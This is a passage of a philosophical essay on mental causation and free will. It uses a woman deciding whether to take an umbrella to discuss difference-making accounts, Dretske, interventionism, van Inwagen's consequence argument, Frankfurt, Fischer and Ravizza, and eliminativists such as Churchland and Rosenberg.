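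Suppose that two brain states, *N*₁ and *N*₂, can each realise the woman's intention to take the umbrella, and that either would move her hand to the handle. This morning she is in *N*₁, but she would have been in *N*₂ if a few neurons had fired a little earlier.

| Possible cause | If it occurred, would she take the umbrella? | If it did not occur, would she leave the umbrella? |
|---|---|---|
| Her intention | Yes, through *N*₁ or *N*₂ | Yes |
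| *N*₁ | Yes | No, because she would be in *N*₂ and take it anyway |

The intention satisfies both conditionals, but *N*₁ satisfies only the positive one. More generally, List and Menzies prove that a mental state, and not the particular brain state that realises it, makes the difference to an effect if and only if the mental state satisfies both conditionals and the effect would still occur after some small changes in how the brain realises that state. They call such a relation realisation-insensitive. In these cases the mental cause excludes the physical one, rather than the reverse.

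Whether a given action is like this is an empirical question. If *N*₂ would have given the woman a cramp and kept her hand still, she could have had the same intention without taking the umbrella. The positive conditional would then be false of her intention, and *N*₁, rather than her intention, would make the difference.

A neuroscientist might object that *N*₁ is a poor rival to the intention, because nobody explains behaviour by the exact state of every neuron. She would look for a broader pattern of activity, present in both *N*₁ and *N*₂ and absent when people don't intend to take umbrellas. Such a pattern would satisfy both conditionals as well as the intention does. The result about realisation-insensitive causes doesn't exclude this, since it compares a mental state only with its particular realiser. But if the pattern were present exactly when people had the intention, it would be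 natural to say that she had found the intention in the brain, not a replacement for it.

### How learning could make content matter

Even if the woman's intention made the difference, the fact that it was about an umbrella may not have mattered. Fred Dretske tried to answer this worry in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ringing, but the press rings a bell rather than turning on the hall light because of how an electrician wired the house. Dretske called the press a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause. He held that what our beliefs are about is one of the structuring causes of what we do.

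Applied to the umbrella, the account goes like this:

1. When the woman was a child, a certain state of her brain, *R*, tended to occur when it was raining. In Dretske's terms, *R* indicated rain.
2. If she took an umbrella when *R* occurred, she stayed dry, and if she didn't, she got wet.
3. Learning therefore strengthened the connection between *R* and the movement of taking an umbrella. It did so because *R* indicated rain. A state that came and went whatever the weather would not have led to the same rewards.
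4. *R* thereby acquired the function of indicating rain, and this function gives *R* its content.
5. When *R* occurs this morning, its electrical and chemical properties trigger the movement. But *R* leads to that movement, and not to some other one, because of what *R* indicated.

Dretske also thought that behaviour is the whole process in which *R* causes the hand to move, not just the movement. If so, whatever explains why *R* causes that movement explains her behaviour, and part of the explanation is that *R* indicated rain.

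One objection is that the learning took place among neurons, which respond to nearby signals and not to rain. Dretske could reply that the signals depended on the rain, because taking an umbrella would not have kept the child dry if *R* had occurred regardless of the weather. The reply works only if such dependence is enough for causal relevance.

Dretske's account also puts the influence of content years in the past, when learning connected *R* to the movement, but we think that what the woman believes matters now. The account works best for habits, and people also act on beliefs that they have never had before. If she reads that a pipe has burst and the street is under water, she will put on boots, although no earlier reward connected this belief with boots. Perhaps she learned the parts of the belief separately, but that leaves unexplained how their contents combine to guide a new action.

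### Does the belief merely tag along?

Kim defended the exclusion principle by assuming that a cause has to produce its effect, as one billiard ball sets another moving. Dependence alone seemed too weak to Kim. A storm follows when a barometer falls, and there may be a sense in which there would have been no storm if the barometer hadn't fallen, but barometers don't cause storms. Both depend on air pressure. Kim suspected that beliefs are like barometers, and that actions depend on them only because beliefs depend on the neurons that cause the actions. In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim asked philosophers who rely on such conditionals to explain why the ones about beliefs are true in a way that the one about the barometer isn't.

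One test of whether a belief causes a hand to move is whether the hand would still move if the neurons stayed the same but the belief were gone. Norman Malcolm uses a version of this test in his example of a man on a ladder, who would supposedly have climbed in the same way without wanting his hat. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer replied that the test is too strict, because neurons would fail it too. If a person still decided to turn on a light but lacked the particular neural state that accompanied the decision, they would normally still flip the switch. For anyone who thinks that brain states guarantee mental states, the more basic problem is that nobody could take away the belief and keep the neurons the same.

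Weslake builds a defence of mental causation on this point, using the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention is a change to *X* from outside that can affect *Y* only through *X*. Moving the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the barometer, and it doesn't bring on a storm. The theory therefore supports Kim's distinction between barometers and real causes.

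Michael Baumgartner objected that the theory also implies that beliefs cause nothing. Any change to the woman's belief has to change her neurons, and her neurons affect her hand. Because the change reaches her hand by this second route, it doesn't count as an intervention on her belief.

Weslake answers by amending the definition. Two variables belong in the same causal model only if each can be set independently of the other. If the neurons guarantee the belief, the two can't be set independently, so they never appear together in a model, and the neurons don't count as a second route. An experimenter testing whether a belief affects behaviour must control for its independent causes, but not for the neurons that realise the belief. This fits how scientists work. A chemist testing whether boiling breaks flasks doesn't try to stop the boiling while keeping every molecule moving as before.

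The amendment does not give souls a causal role. A dualist thinks the soul could change while the neurons stayed the same, so the soul and the neurons do belong in one model. If physical causes suffice for what the body does, changing the soul alone would change nothing, so the soul would have no effects.

Content is a harder case, and Weslake admits that it exposes a weakness in interventionism. On many theories, what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings, so her neurons alone don't guarantee it. If we held her neurons fixed and changed her belief by changing her surroundings, her hand would move just as before. But if we held her surroundings fixed and changed her belief by changing her neurons, her hand might do something else. For an interventionist, a belief is a cause if it makes a difference in at least one model.

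But a pocket calculator meets the same condition. What its states mean depends on its circuits and on how people interpret them. If we keep the interpretation the same and change the meaning by changing the state of the circuits, the calculator may display a different number, yet the meanings don't cause the display. Air has the same structure, but we do count it as a cause. It helps a match to light, although only the oxygen matters and we could replace the other gases without putting out the flame. So interventionists still have to explain why beliefs are like air and not like the meanings in a calculator.

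Dretske's account suggests part of an explanation. The meanings of the calculator's states affected its wiring only because engineers had thoughts about numbers, whereas the rain shaped the woman's brain through her own learning, without anyone else interpreting her neurons. This difference is real, but the explanation depends on how well Dretske answers the objections about learning and new beliefs.

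Kim could still object that none of this is production. But if causes must transmit a push to their effects, neurons don't move hands either. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that muscles contract when a chemical signal shifts a protein that was blocking the fibres from pulling, so the signal removes an obstacle rather than supplying a push. Anyone who accepts that neurons cause movements already accepts the kind of cause that difference-making accounts describe, so it seems unfair to demand more from beliefs.

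### Taking an umbrella and moving a hand

Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu used conditionals like List and Menzies's but gave mental states a smaller causal role. The woman's hand followed one exact path to the umbrella. With the same intention, it might have followed a path a millimetre higher, so the positive conditional is false and her intention did not cause that exact movement. Her intention did cause her action of taking the umbrella, which she would have performed by either path. On their view, mental states have effects at their own level, while exact physical movements have only physical causes.

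Moore discusses an objection to this view that Kim named after Jonathan Edwards, the American theologian who thought that God re-creates the world at every moment. The lines on a page determine that it has a picture of Bugs Bunny on it, no matter who drew them or what happened before. In the same way, the exact movement of the woman's body seems to determine that she is taking an umbrella, which would leave her earlier intention with no causal role.

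Moore replies that this would rule out far too much. The marble's present structure determines the shape of Michelangelo's *David*, but Michelangelo still carved it. Moore also appeals to the causal theory of action, which Davidson made popular in 1963. On this theory, a movement is an action only if the agent's reasons cause it. A patient's leg could move in exactly the same way in a reflex as in a deliberate kick. Similarly, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, though a tanning lamp could leave the skin in the same condition. So the woman's movement alone doesn't determine whether she has acted, and her intention is still needed.

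This reply helps someone who accepts that people act, but it will not persuade an epiphenomenalist, who can say that if actions need mental causes, there are no actions. Zhong and Pernu also conceded more than they needed to. The closing of the woman's hand around the handle is a physical event that could have come about by many exact paths. Her hand would close if she had the intention and wouldn't if she didn't, so her intention causes this physical event by the same conditionals.

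### The consequence argument

If beliefs and intentions cause actions, they could do so in a deterministic world. An incompatibilist can accept this and still argue that nobody in such a world has free will. The best-known such argument is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which List's critics use against the idea that people have options at the psychological level.

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen set the argument out as a proof. Let N*p* mean "*p* is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The proof uses two rules, which van Inwagen called Alpha and Beta:

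- Alpha: if *p* is logically necessary, then N*p*.
- Beta: if N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

Let *H* describe the state of the world long before there were people, *L* state the laws of nature, and *P* be "the woman takes the umbrella this morning".

1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if *H* and *L*, then *P*.
2. So necessarily, if *H*, then (if *L* then *P*).
3. So N(if *H*, then (if *L* then *P*)), by Alpha.
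4. N*H*, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. So N(if *L* then *P*), by Beta.
6. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. So N*P*, by Beta.

Nobody, including the woman, has any choice about whether she takes the umbrella.

Some compatibilists reply that "she could have left it" only means that she would have left it if she had chosen to, which can be true even if determinism is true. Other compatibilists reject this account of ability. A man with a severe phobia might touch a spider if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say he is able to touch it.

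Thomas McKay and David Johnson (1996) found a problem with Beta. With Alpha, it implies that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Suppose that a fair coin lies on a table all day and nobody tosses it. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for tails. But someone did have a choice about whether both facts were true, because she could have tossed the coin.

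Van Inwagen accepted that Beta is invalid, but the argument is easy to repair. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield replaced Beta with the rule that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and *p* logically entails *q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*. If nobody has a choice about *H* and *L* taken together, it follows in one step that nobody has a choice about *P*.

David Lewis's 1981 reply applies to the repaired argument too. Lewis agreed that if the woman had left the umbrella, either the past or the laws would have been different, and he thought it would be the laws. But he distinguished two abilities. It would be incredible if she could do something that would itself break a law or cause something to break one. It is less incredible that she could do something that would have happened only if a law had already been broken, perhaps by a few neurons firing differently just before. According to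 Lewis, a compatibilist needs only the less incredible ability, and the consequence argument seems to work only if we confuse the two.

Lewis's distinction shows that compatibilists don't have to believe in miraculous powers. But an incompatibilist will say that an ability matters little if a person could use it only in a world with slightly different laws. The two sides then disagree about what "able" means in claims about freedom, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

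### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt questioned whether freedom needs alternatives, and in a 1969 paper he described cases like this one. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in a woman's brain that will make her take her umbrella if she shows any sign of deciding to leave it. She decides to take it for her own reasons, and the device never switches on. She couldn't have left the umbrella, but that played no part in what she did, and she seems as responsible as anyone else who takes an umbrella.

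In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt proposed that a person acts freely if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Human beings have desires about their own desires, such as the unwilling addict's wish not to act on his craving for a drug. When he takes the drug, he doesn't act freely, because the craving moves him against that wish. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it, so he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't resist it. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

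This account holds whether or not determinism is true, because earlier causes could produce desires that fit together as easily as desires that clash. But it depends on mental causation, because if no desire moves anyone to do anything, nobody can be moved by the desire she prefers.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants. If it needs the support of a still higher desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. A manipulator could also implant both the craving and the wish to act on it. Frankfurt accepted that such a person acts freely. Most people find this hard to believe, which suggests that it also matters where our desires come from.

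### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza looked at the process that leads to an action. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they describe a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of controls. The learner steers left, and the instructor does nothing. If she had steered any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car left. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she guided it left herself. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and think it is enough for moral responsibility.

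Guidance control requires that the process behind the action belongs to the agent and responds to reasons. We test responsiveness by keeping the process the same and changing the reasons. If the forecast had been dry, or a neighbour with a sick child had asked for the umbrella, the woman would have left it. A kleptomaniac, by contrast, might steal even with a police officer beside him. Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to recognise reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and to act on at least some of those that favour doing something else. They keep the second condition weak so that someone who sees good reasons to stop eating cake but carries on is still responsible.

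An input-output system can meet these conditions. The woman's output this morning is *g*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is her state and *x* is the rain she sees. Step 1 of the argument from free will implies that there is only one output for this *s* and this *x*, but not that the output would be the same if *x* were a dry forecast or a neighbour's request. The kleptomaniac and the woman may both be input-output systems, but they differ in how their outputs vary with their reasons. If this is the control that free will requires, then step 2, the claim that no input-output system has free will, is false.

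Varying with the input is not enough to count as responding to reasons, since a thermostat's behavior also varies with its input and it has no reasons. The woman responds to the rain as a reason because she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. Fischer and Ravizza's account therefore assumes that she has mental states about something, so it can't support the claim that those states get their content from her freedom.

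The hardest cases for compatibilists involve manipulation. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists controlling a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly, responds to reasons and commits a murder he fully endorses. Most people would say he isn't to blame. Pereboom then changes the story step by step, until the causes are an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and asks what difference could make the man responsible. Fischer and Ravizza can say that he must have come to regard the process that leads to his actions as his own in the right way, but Pereboom can describe a man who has. A compatibilist must either find the step at which the man becomes responsible or accept that he was responsible from the beginning. Whether or not he is responsible, though, his plan is about his victim even in the first version.

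### What the two compatibilisms share

Bernstein and Wilson compare the common strategy of soft determinists with that of nonreductive physicalists. Neither group adds a cause that a complete physics would leave out. Nonreductive physicalists accept that the brain state is sufficient for the action, and look for the belief's contribution within what the brain state does. Soft determinists accept the whole chain of causes that leads to a choice, and look within it for the part that makes the choice free. For Frankfurt that part is the agreement between a person's desires, and for Fischer and Ravizza it is the process that responds to reasons.

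This creates a difficulty for hard determinists who deny free will because they think earlier sufficient causes leave a person's choices with no causal role. The same reasoning suggests that sufficient neural causes leave her beliefs with no causal role, which most hard determinists don't want to say. They can avoid the problem by relying instead on van Inwagen's argument, which concerns what we have a choice about and doesn't assume that our choices have no effects.

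### How a belief acts on a brain

On all these accounts, the woman's belief affects her brain but does not act on it from outside. When she sees the rain, a pattern of brain activity forms that realises her belief. This pattern, together with the activity that realises her wish to stay dry, then leads to activity in the areas that prepare movement, and she reaches for the umbrella. If she had believed that the sky was clear, the later activity would have been different.

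The belief can change the brain later, but it doesn't act on the neurons that realise it while they are realising it. Similarly, boiling consists in water molecules moving in a certain way, so it doesn't set them in motion, but it can break a flask a second later. Step B of the argument from physical causes, that the mind never acts on the brain, is true if "the mind" means something separate from the brain's activity, but false if the mind is what some of that activity realises, because one stretch of thinking regularly changes the next. For example, when the woman trusts a dry forecast and gets soaked, the connections between some of her neurons change, and she may not believe that forecast the next time she hears it.

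## What follows if beliefs or free will do not exist?

Compatibilists try to keep both free will and the mind's influence on the brain. Other philosophers think we must give up either free will or beliefs, and it matters which. Those who deny free will think our choices are not up to us in some demanding sense, while those who deny beliefs think we have no thoughts to base a choice on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* counts Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in 1770, as an eliminativist about free will only. Holbach thought nothing in human psychology matches our ordinary idea of freedom, but he still explained people's actions by their ideas and motives.

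| | People have free will | People lack free will |
|---|---|---|
| **People have beliefs** | compatibilists, libertarians | Holbach, Galen Strawson, Derk Pereboom, Robert Sapolsky |
| **People lack beliefs** | almost nobody | Alexander Rosenberg |

Almost no one denies that beliefs exist while accepting free will, but Patricia Churchland comes closest. She expects neuroscientists to replace the concept of belief, yet she says that people who act knowingly and without coercion have free will. It is hard to see how anyone could act knowingly without beliefs. Most accounts of free will also require beliefs, so people who deny that beliefs exist usually have to deny free will too.

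Step 3 of the argument from free will claims that a mental state is about something only if its owner has free will. If this is true, the position in the top right corner, that people have beliefs but not free will, is impossible. Most people who deny free will hold that position.

### Everyday psychology as a theory

The philosophers who deny beliefs don't start from free will. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave the best-known argument, which runs like this:

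1. Our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, is a theory.
2. It explains little, it has hardly improved in 2,500 years, and it doesn't fit with neuroscience.
3. When a theory does this badly, the things it posits may well not exist.
4. So beliefs and desires may well not exist.

In support of step 1, Churchland argued that explaining and predicting behaviour takes general laws, and that folk psychology has them. For example, anyone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true, and anyone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. Churchland compared "believes that *p*" with "has a mass of *n*", because folk psychology's laws relate propositions by logic much as physical laws relate numbers by arithmetic. On this account, aboutness is a feature of the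 theory's concepts and gives us no reason to think that minds are beyond physics. Looking inward cannot settle the matter either, because we notice our own beliefs only by applying the theory to ourselves, and we could be as wrong about them as people once were when they felt sure they could see the heavens turning.

Step 2 depends on the failures of folk psychology. The theory explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It describes learning as the handling of beliefs, but a baby has to learn how to have beliefs. We are barely better than Sophocles at explaining people in these terms, and we apply the theory to fewer things than people once did, when they explained storms by the anger of the sea. Meanwhile, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have combined into one account of human beings, in which beliefs have no obvious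 place.

A functionalist will object that beliefs are defined by their causes and effects, so no discovery about neurons could displace them. Churchland parodied this defence by applying it to alchemy, to show that it could rescue any theory. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have replied that "ensouled by mercury" just means being in whatever state makes a thing shine and melt.

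The parody is a good warning, but folk psychology has a much better record than alchemy. If the woman with the umbrella agrees on Monday to meet a friend at the station at noon on Friday, anyone who knows about the plan can predict where their two bodies will probably be four days later. No neuroscientist could do that from a brain scan. Churchland replies that a popular theory often looks successful until a rival appears, as the phlogiston theory of burning did. That is true, but it only shows that a theory's success doesn't prove it true.

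The other complaints are weaker. A theory can be incomplete without being false, and failing to explain sleep is no more a fault in folk psychology than in economics. Defenders of folk psychology also argue that it has not stagnated, since it has prompted fruitful research in scientific psychology.

Even a badly flawed theory may be about something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses light and demons as contrasting examples. Physicists completely changed their account of light when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but they never concluded that light didn't exist. When doctors explained strange behaviour by brain disorders, they found nothing in their new theories that resembled a demon. Churchland expects beliefs to be rejected as demons were. Yet in one future he imagined, neuroscientists describe a person's state as a solid shape in four or five dimensions,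 and the sentences she would accept are its one-dimensional projections, like shadows on a wall. He allowed that such sentences carry significant information about the state. In that case, "she believes that it is raining" would be a crude description of something real, which makes belief seem more like light.

Stephen Stich, who had made a case against belief in 1983, later decided that there is no principled way to say how wrong a theory must be before we can conclude that the things it posits don't exist. People who defend beliefs have the same problem, though hardly anyone thinks it leaves open whether demons exist.

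### The rat in the maze

*How to be an Eliminativist* (Rosenberg, 2022) argues that neuroscientists now have the rival theory that Churchland could only imagine. Its main evidence comes from rats. Cells near the hippocampus, a part of the brain vital for memory, fire differently depending on the rat's direction and speed and on the size and shape of its enclosure. "Place cells" in the hippocampus combine these signals. Researchers can tell where the rat is by recording which place cells are firing, and they can predict which path it will take from other patterns.

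According to Rosenberg, the order and strength of the cells' firing fully explain how the rat navigates. He argues that the cells guide the rat as a belief about its location would, but nothing in them is about a location. Since human brains contain the same kinds of cells in a similar arrangement, he concludes that we have no beliefs either.

In an earlier book, Rosenberg also gave a regress argument, which *A Guide to Reality, Part 13*, a post on the blog Whereof One Can Speak, retells. Suppose that certain neurons store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If they are about Paris only because other neurons interpret them that way, then those other neurons must be about the first set, which requires a third set to interpret them, and so on. The regress shows that aboutness can't always come from an interpreter, but Dretske and Millikan never said that it did. On their accounts,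 a state gets its content from its history and its function.

Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, objects that Rosenberg can't deny aboutness and also say that the brain stores information and misinformation, because both involve aboutness. Rosenberg replies that he means information in the engineer's sense, in which one event carries information about another if it changes the other's probability. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, even if nobody is thinking of fire. This answers the objection about information but not the one about misinformation. Smoke can't misinform, so the reply doesn't explain how a rat can be wrong about where it is.

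For the other half, Rosenberg needs something like functions, and he accepts an account that has them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that a brain state represents something outside the animal if the animal uses a correlation or structural match between the two to do a job that evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has stabilised. Rosenberg says this isn't real aboutness, because Shea sets aside consciousness, the giving of reasons and any likeness to sentences. But a rat might be moved to a lookalike maze, where its place cells fire as they did in the old one and send it to the wrong corner. Dretske or Millikan would say the rat has misrepresented where it is. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a state must do to count as being about something, and Rosenberg grants that theories of this kind came close to explaining content.

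Rosenberg also has to explain why it seems so obvious that our thoughts are about things. Terence Horgan and John Tienson ask people to listen to "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". It sounds like noise until we remember that "to dog" means to follow. Then it means roughly that dogs followed by dogs follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the difference is that the later experience has content. Rosenberg thinks the only difference is in the mental images that go through our heads. This is hard to accept, since two people can picture different dogs, or none, and understand the sentence in the same way.

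If Rosenberg is right, there is no puzzle about how beliefs act on the brain, because there are no beliefs. An epiphenomenalist thinks the woman's belief exists but has no effects. Rosenberg thinks she has no belief, so there is no rival cause for her neurons to exclude when they move her hand. He regards talk of beliefs as a useful illusion that helped early humans cooperate.

Rosenberg and Churchland also conclude that there are no beliefs, but they need one more premise than the argument from physical causes does. They argue that physical causes suffice for what the brain does, and that nothing among those causes is enough like a belief to count as one. A functionalist or an identity theorist can accept everything they say about neurons and still reject the second premise.

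### Can anyone assert that there are no beliefs?

To many philosophers, denying that beliefs exist seems self-refuting. The simplest argument is that nobody can sincerely assert something without believing it, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. In *Saving Belief* (1987), Baker argued that we can't do without concepts such as belief in any attempt to know things, and she called one chapter "The Threat of Cognitive Suicide".

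Paul Churchland replies that his critics assume an assertion needs a belief behind it, which is part of the theory he wants to replace. He compares them to a vitalist who assumes that life needs vital spirit, a comparison Patricia Churchland also used against Eccles.

He is right that the critics have assumed something he rejects. But the comparison is too favourable to his view, because biologists went on to explain life without vital spirit, and nobody has yet explained assertion without belief. Rosenberg offers the start of an explanation, taken from the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. In a signalling game, a sender can see which of two situations holds and a receiver can't. The sender gives one of two signals, the receiver takes one of two actions, and both gain only if the action suits the situation. At first the signals and responses are random. Combinations that work become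 more common, through learning or natural selection, until each signal reliably goes with one situation. Skyrms showed that this can happen even among microorganisms, so coordination by signals doesn't require thought.

Whether it can happen without content is a separate question. Millikan would say that these signals, like a beaver's tail slap, mean whatever they had to match for the responses to be useful.

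Paul Boghossian made a more careful case in 1990, arguing that the reasons for denying content to thoughts apply equally to sentences. If so, the sentence "there are no beliefs" has no content either, and no conditions under which it would be true. An eliminativist might answer that calling a sentence true adds nothing to it, so that "'snow is white' is true" only repeats that snow is white. Boghossian replied that eliminativists can't rely on this thin notion of truth, because their claim that meaningful-looking sentences lack truth conditions needs a more substantial one.

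Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, argues that all arguments that eliminativism is incoherent beg the question in the same way. He and Georges Rey objected that Boghossian attributes to eliminativists a truth-conditional view of meaning that many of them reject. Eliminativists would have to supply a different view, and Devitt and Rey conclude that the size of that task makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent. Rosenberg accepts the task. He doubts that anyone knows what property "true" names, given paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", and suggests looking for whatever property predictively successful theories share. He calls it "eurt", which is "true" backwards.

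Devitt seems right that a world in which no creature has beliefs is not a contradiction, even if nobody in it could say so. But people who deny that beliefs exist have more and more to explain. Rosenberg judges theories by their predictions, and a prediction looks like a claim about the future, so he also needs a new account of prediction.

### Denying only free will

Philosophers who deny only free will don't pay that price. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, which he set out in 1994, is the most direct case:

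1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in some mental respects.
3. For that, you must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of principles or preferences that you already had.
4. You must then be responsible for those principles too, so you must have chosen them on the basis of earlier ones, and so on without end.
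5. So nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Strawson's argument doesn't depend on determinism. If chance changed your character, that would be luck, and you wouldn't be responsible for it either. Strawson accepts that we feel free. He imagines someone who goes to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note and finds a person collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. The choice seems completely up to them, and it would still seem so if they believed in determinism.

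Dennett answers regresses of this sort with a parallel argument about mammals. If every mammal has a mammal for a mother, there was no first mammal. But there have been only finitely many mammals, so there must have been a first if there were any at all. The argument concludes that there are no mammals. The mistake is to assume that mammals couldn't have arisen gradually from non-mammals, and perhaps responsibility also arises gradually, as a child grows up. Strawson can reply that how a child grows up is itself a matter of luck. That is true, but it doesn't explain why responsibility should require that a person's development not depend on luck at any stage.

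According to Caruso's (2014) summary of *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom denies that people have the control they would need to deserve praise or blame in a basic sense, simply for what they did and whether or not blaming them does any good. He thinks that neither determinism nor chance leaves room for this control. People would have it if they were causes in their own right, over and above the events in their brains, but he finds that unlikely given what physicists have discovered. He still accepts a forward-looking kind of responsibility, in which we can ask a wrongdoer to explain himself, make amends and change. We can also detain dangerous people, much as we quarantine people with a dangerous disease even though they don't deserve to be confined.

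In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues against free will by tracing an act back through the brain activity of the previous second, the hormones of that morning, the person's adolescence, childhood and genes, and the culture of their ancestors. He thinks the debate about Libet's experiments misses the point, because what matters is where an intention came from, not whether it was conscious when the person acted. Looking only at the intention, he says, is like judging a film by its last few minutes. To accept that free will exists, he would want to see a neuron or a brain whose activity didn't depend on any of this history.

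The philosopher John Martin Fischer objected in his review of the book that Sapolsky's test builds a demand into free will that most philosophers wouldn't accept. Compatibilists expect every choice to have a history and look for freedom in how a person responds to reasons. Kevin Mitchell, who argued against determinism with Potter and Ellis, published a book the same year defending free will as a product of evolution. Sapolsky's evidence that biology and upbringing shape us is very strong, but it doesn't by itself establish what freedom requires.

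In effect, Strawson, Pereboom and Sapolsky all accept step 2 of the argument from free will, but none accepts step 3. Strawson's regress begins with people who act for reasons. Pereboom's manipulated murderer has a plan, and Sapolsky's question about where an intention came from makes sense only if there was one. Sapolsky also hopes to change his readers' minds, and he explains how experience changes minds by changing brains.

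A defender of step 3 could object that all three have overlooked a consequence of their own view, but they deny only that the woman with the umbrella is the ultimate author of her choice or deserves credit for it. She can notice the rain whether or not she deserves credit for noticing it.

### How a determinist can deliberate

Peter van Inwagen thought that determinists contradict themselves when they deliberate. Levy's *Determinist deliberations* describes his argument that anyone who deliberates thereby shows that she believes she has libertarian freedom, so a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, nearly everyone in the debate agrees that deliberating presupposes a belief in some kind of freedom, but some think this freedom need only be a matter of what the deliberator doesn't yet know.

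Pereboom's account is of the latter sort. It has two conditions, which for a choice between two actions come to roughly this:

- Openness: she isn't certain which of the two she will do, and as far as she can tell, doing either is consistent with everything she regards as settled.
- Efficacy: she believes that if she judged one of them best as a result of deliberating, she would normally do it on that basis.

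Van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors who believes that one of them is locked, but has no idea which. He isn't certain that he won't leave by the left door, so he meets the openness condition. Still, he can't sensibly deliberate about which door to *leave* by, only about which to try. Pereboom can explain this with the efficacy condition, because the man doesn't believe that he would leave by the left door if he judged it best to do so.

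A determinist deciding whether to take an umbrella meets both conditions. She thinks earlier causes have settled whether she will take it, but she doesn't know what the outcome will be, and she thinks her deliberation is one of the causes of that outcome.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) argues that Pereboom still can't explain what separates cases where deliberating would be irrational from cases where he accepts that it is rational. Another critic, Cohen, thinks it would be irrational for someone to deliberate if she believes that a manipulator will have made her perform whichever action she performs. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* argues that she can deliberate rationally, which seems right provided that the manipulation works through her weighing of the reasons. If she would do the same thing whatever she concluded, deliberating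 would be pointless, but then she would fail the efficacy condition.

### Experience against theory

Bernstein and Wilson think we should reject hard determinism and eliminative physicalism for the same reason. Most philosophers reject eliminative physicalism, the view that there are no mental states, because they are surer that mental states exist and have effects than they are of any theoretical premise to the contrary. Bernstein and Wilson argue that since we also seem to experience ourselves choosing freely, we have more reason to believe in free choice than in the premises against it.

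Rejecting the premises is a legitimate way to answer a valid argument. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that determinism is true and, independently, 80 per cent sure that it would rule out free choice. She should then be at least 64 per cent sure (0.8 × 0.8) that nobody chooses freely, and at most 36 per cent sure that somebody does. If she is 95 per cent sure that she chooses freely, her levels of confidence are inconsistent. Logic alone doesn't determine which of them she should change, but Bernstein and Wilson recommend giving up the premises.

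The obvious reply is that her experience could be the same if she weren't free. The sun seems to cross the sky whether it moves or the earth turns, so watching it doesn't tell us which is happening. If, whether or not she was free, she was equally likely to have the experience of choosing, then having it shouldn't change her confidence that she is free.

Defenders of Bernstein and Wilson can respond that a perfect hallucination of rain would also be just like seeing rain, and nobody stops believing in rain for that reason. But we have no independent reason to suspect that we are hallucinating, while hard determinists offer reasons to suspect that we aren't free. Opponents of hard determinism still have to show that those reasons are weak.

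The woman is aware of weighing the rain against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, and of deciding. She isn't aware of an absence of earlier causes, and it is hard to imagine what that awareness would be like. Her experience is therefore good evidence that she makes choices, which Pereboom accepts, but poor evidence that she is their ultimate source, which he denies.

The reply is weaker when applied to beliefs. If it seems to the woman that she believes it is raining, though she believes nothing, she is still in a state in which something seems to be so, and that state has content. C. D. Broad made much the same point in 1925, when he noted that a misjudgement is itself a mental state. Rosenberg avoids this problem by redefining "illusion" as behaviour that doesn't match the surroundings. That is consistent, but he can no longer say that her experience would be the same and would merely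 mislead her, because on his view nothing ever seems to her to be one way rather than another. Someone can therefore be unsure whether anybody chooses freely and still be nearly certain that people have beliefs.

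## Why do people take determinism to cancel the mind?

Pereboom and Sapolsky deny free will but accept that people's beliefs affect what they do. Many people who haven't studied philosophy treat the two questions as one. After reading about a universe in which earlier events cause everything, they often agree that what a person there wants or believes has no effect on what she does. Philosophers call this idea bypassing, because the causes of an action would go around the person's mind instead of through it. Someone who finds this idea natural may conclude that if the brain is deterministic, the mind has no effect on action, without noticing that the arguments for that conclusion need further premises.

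### The early surveys

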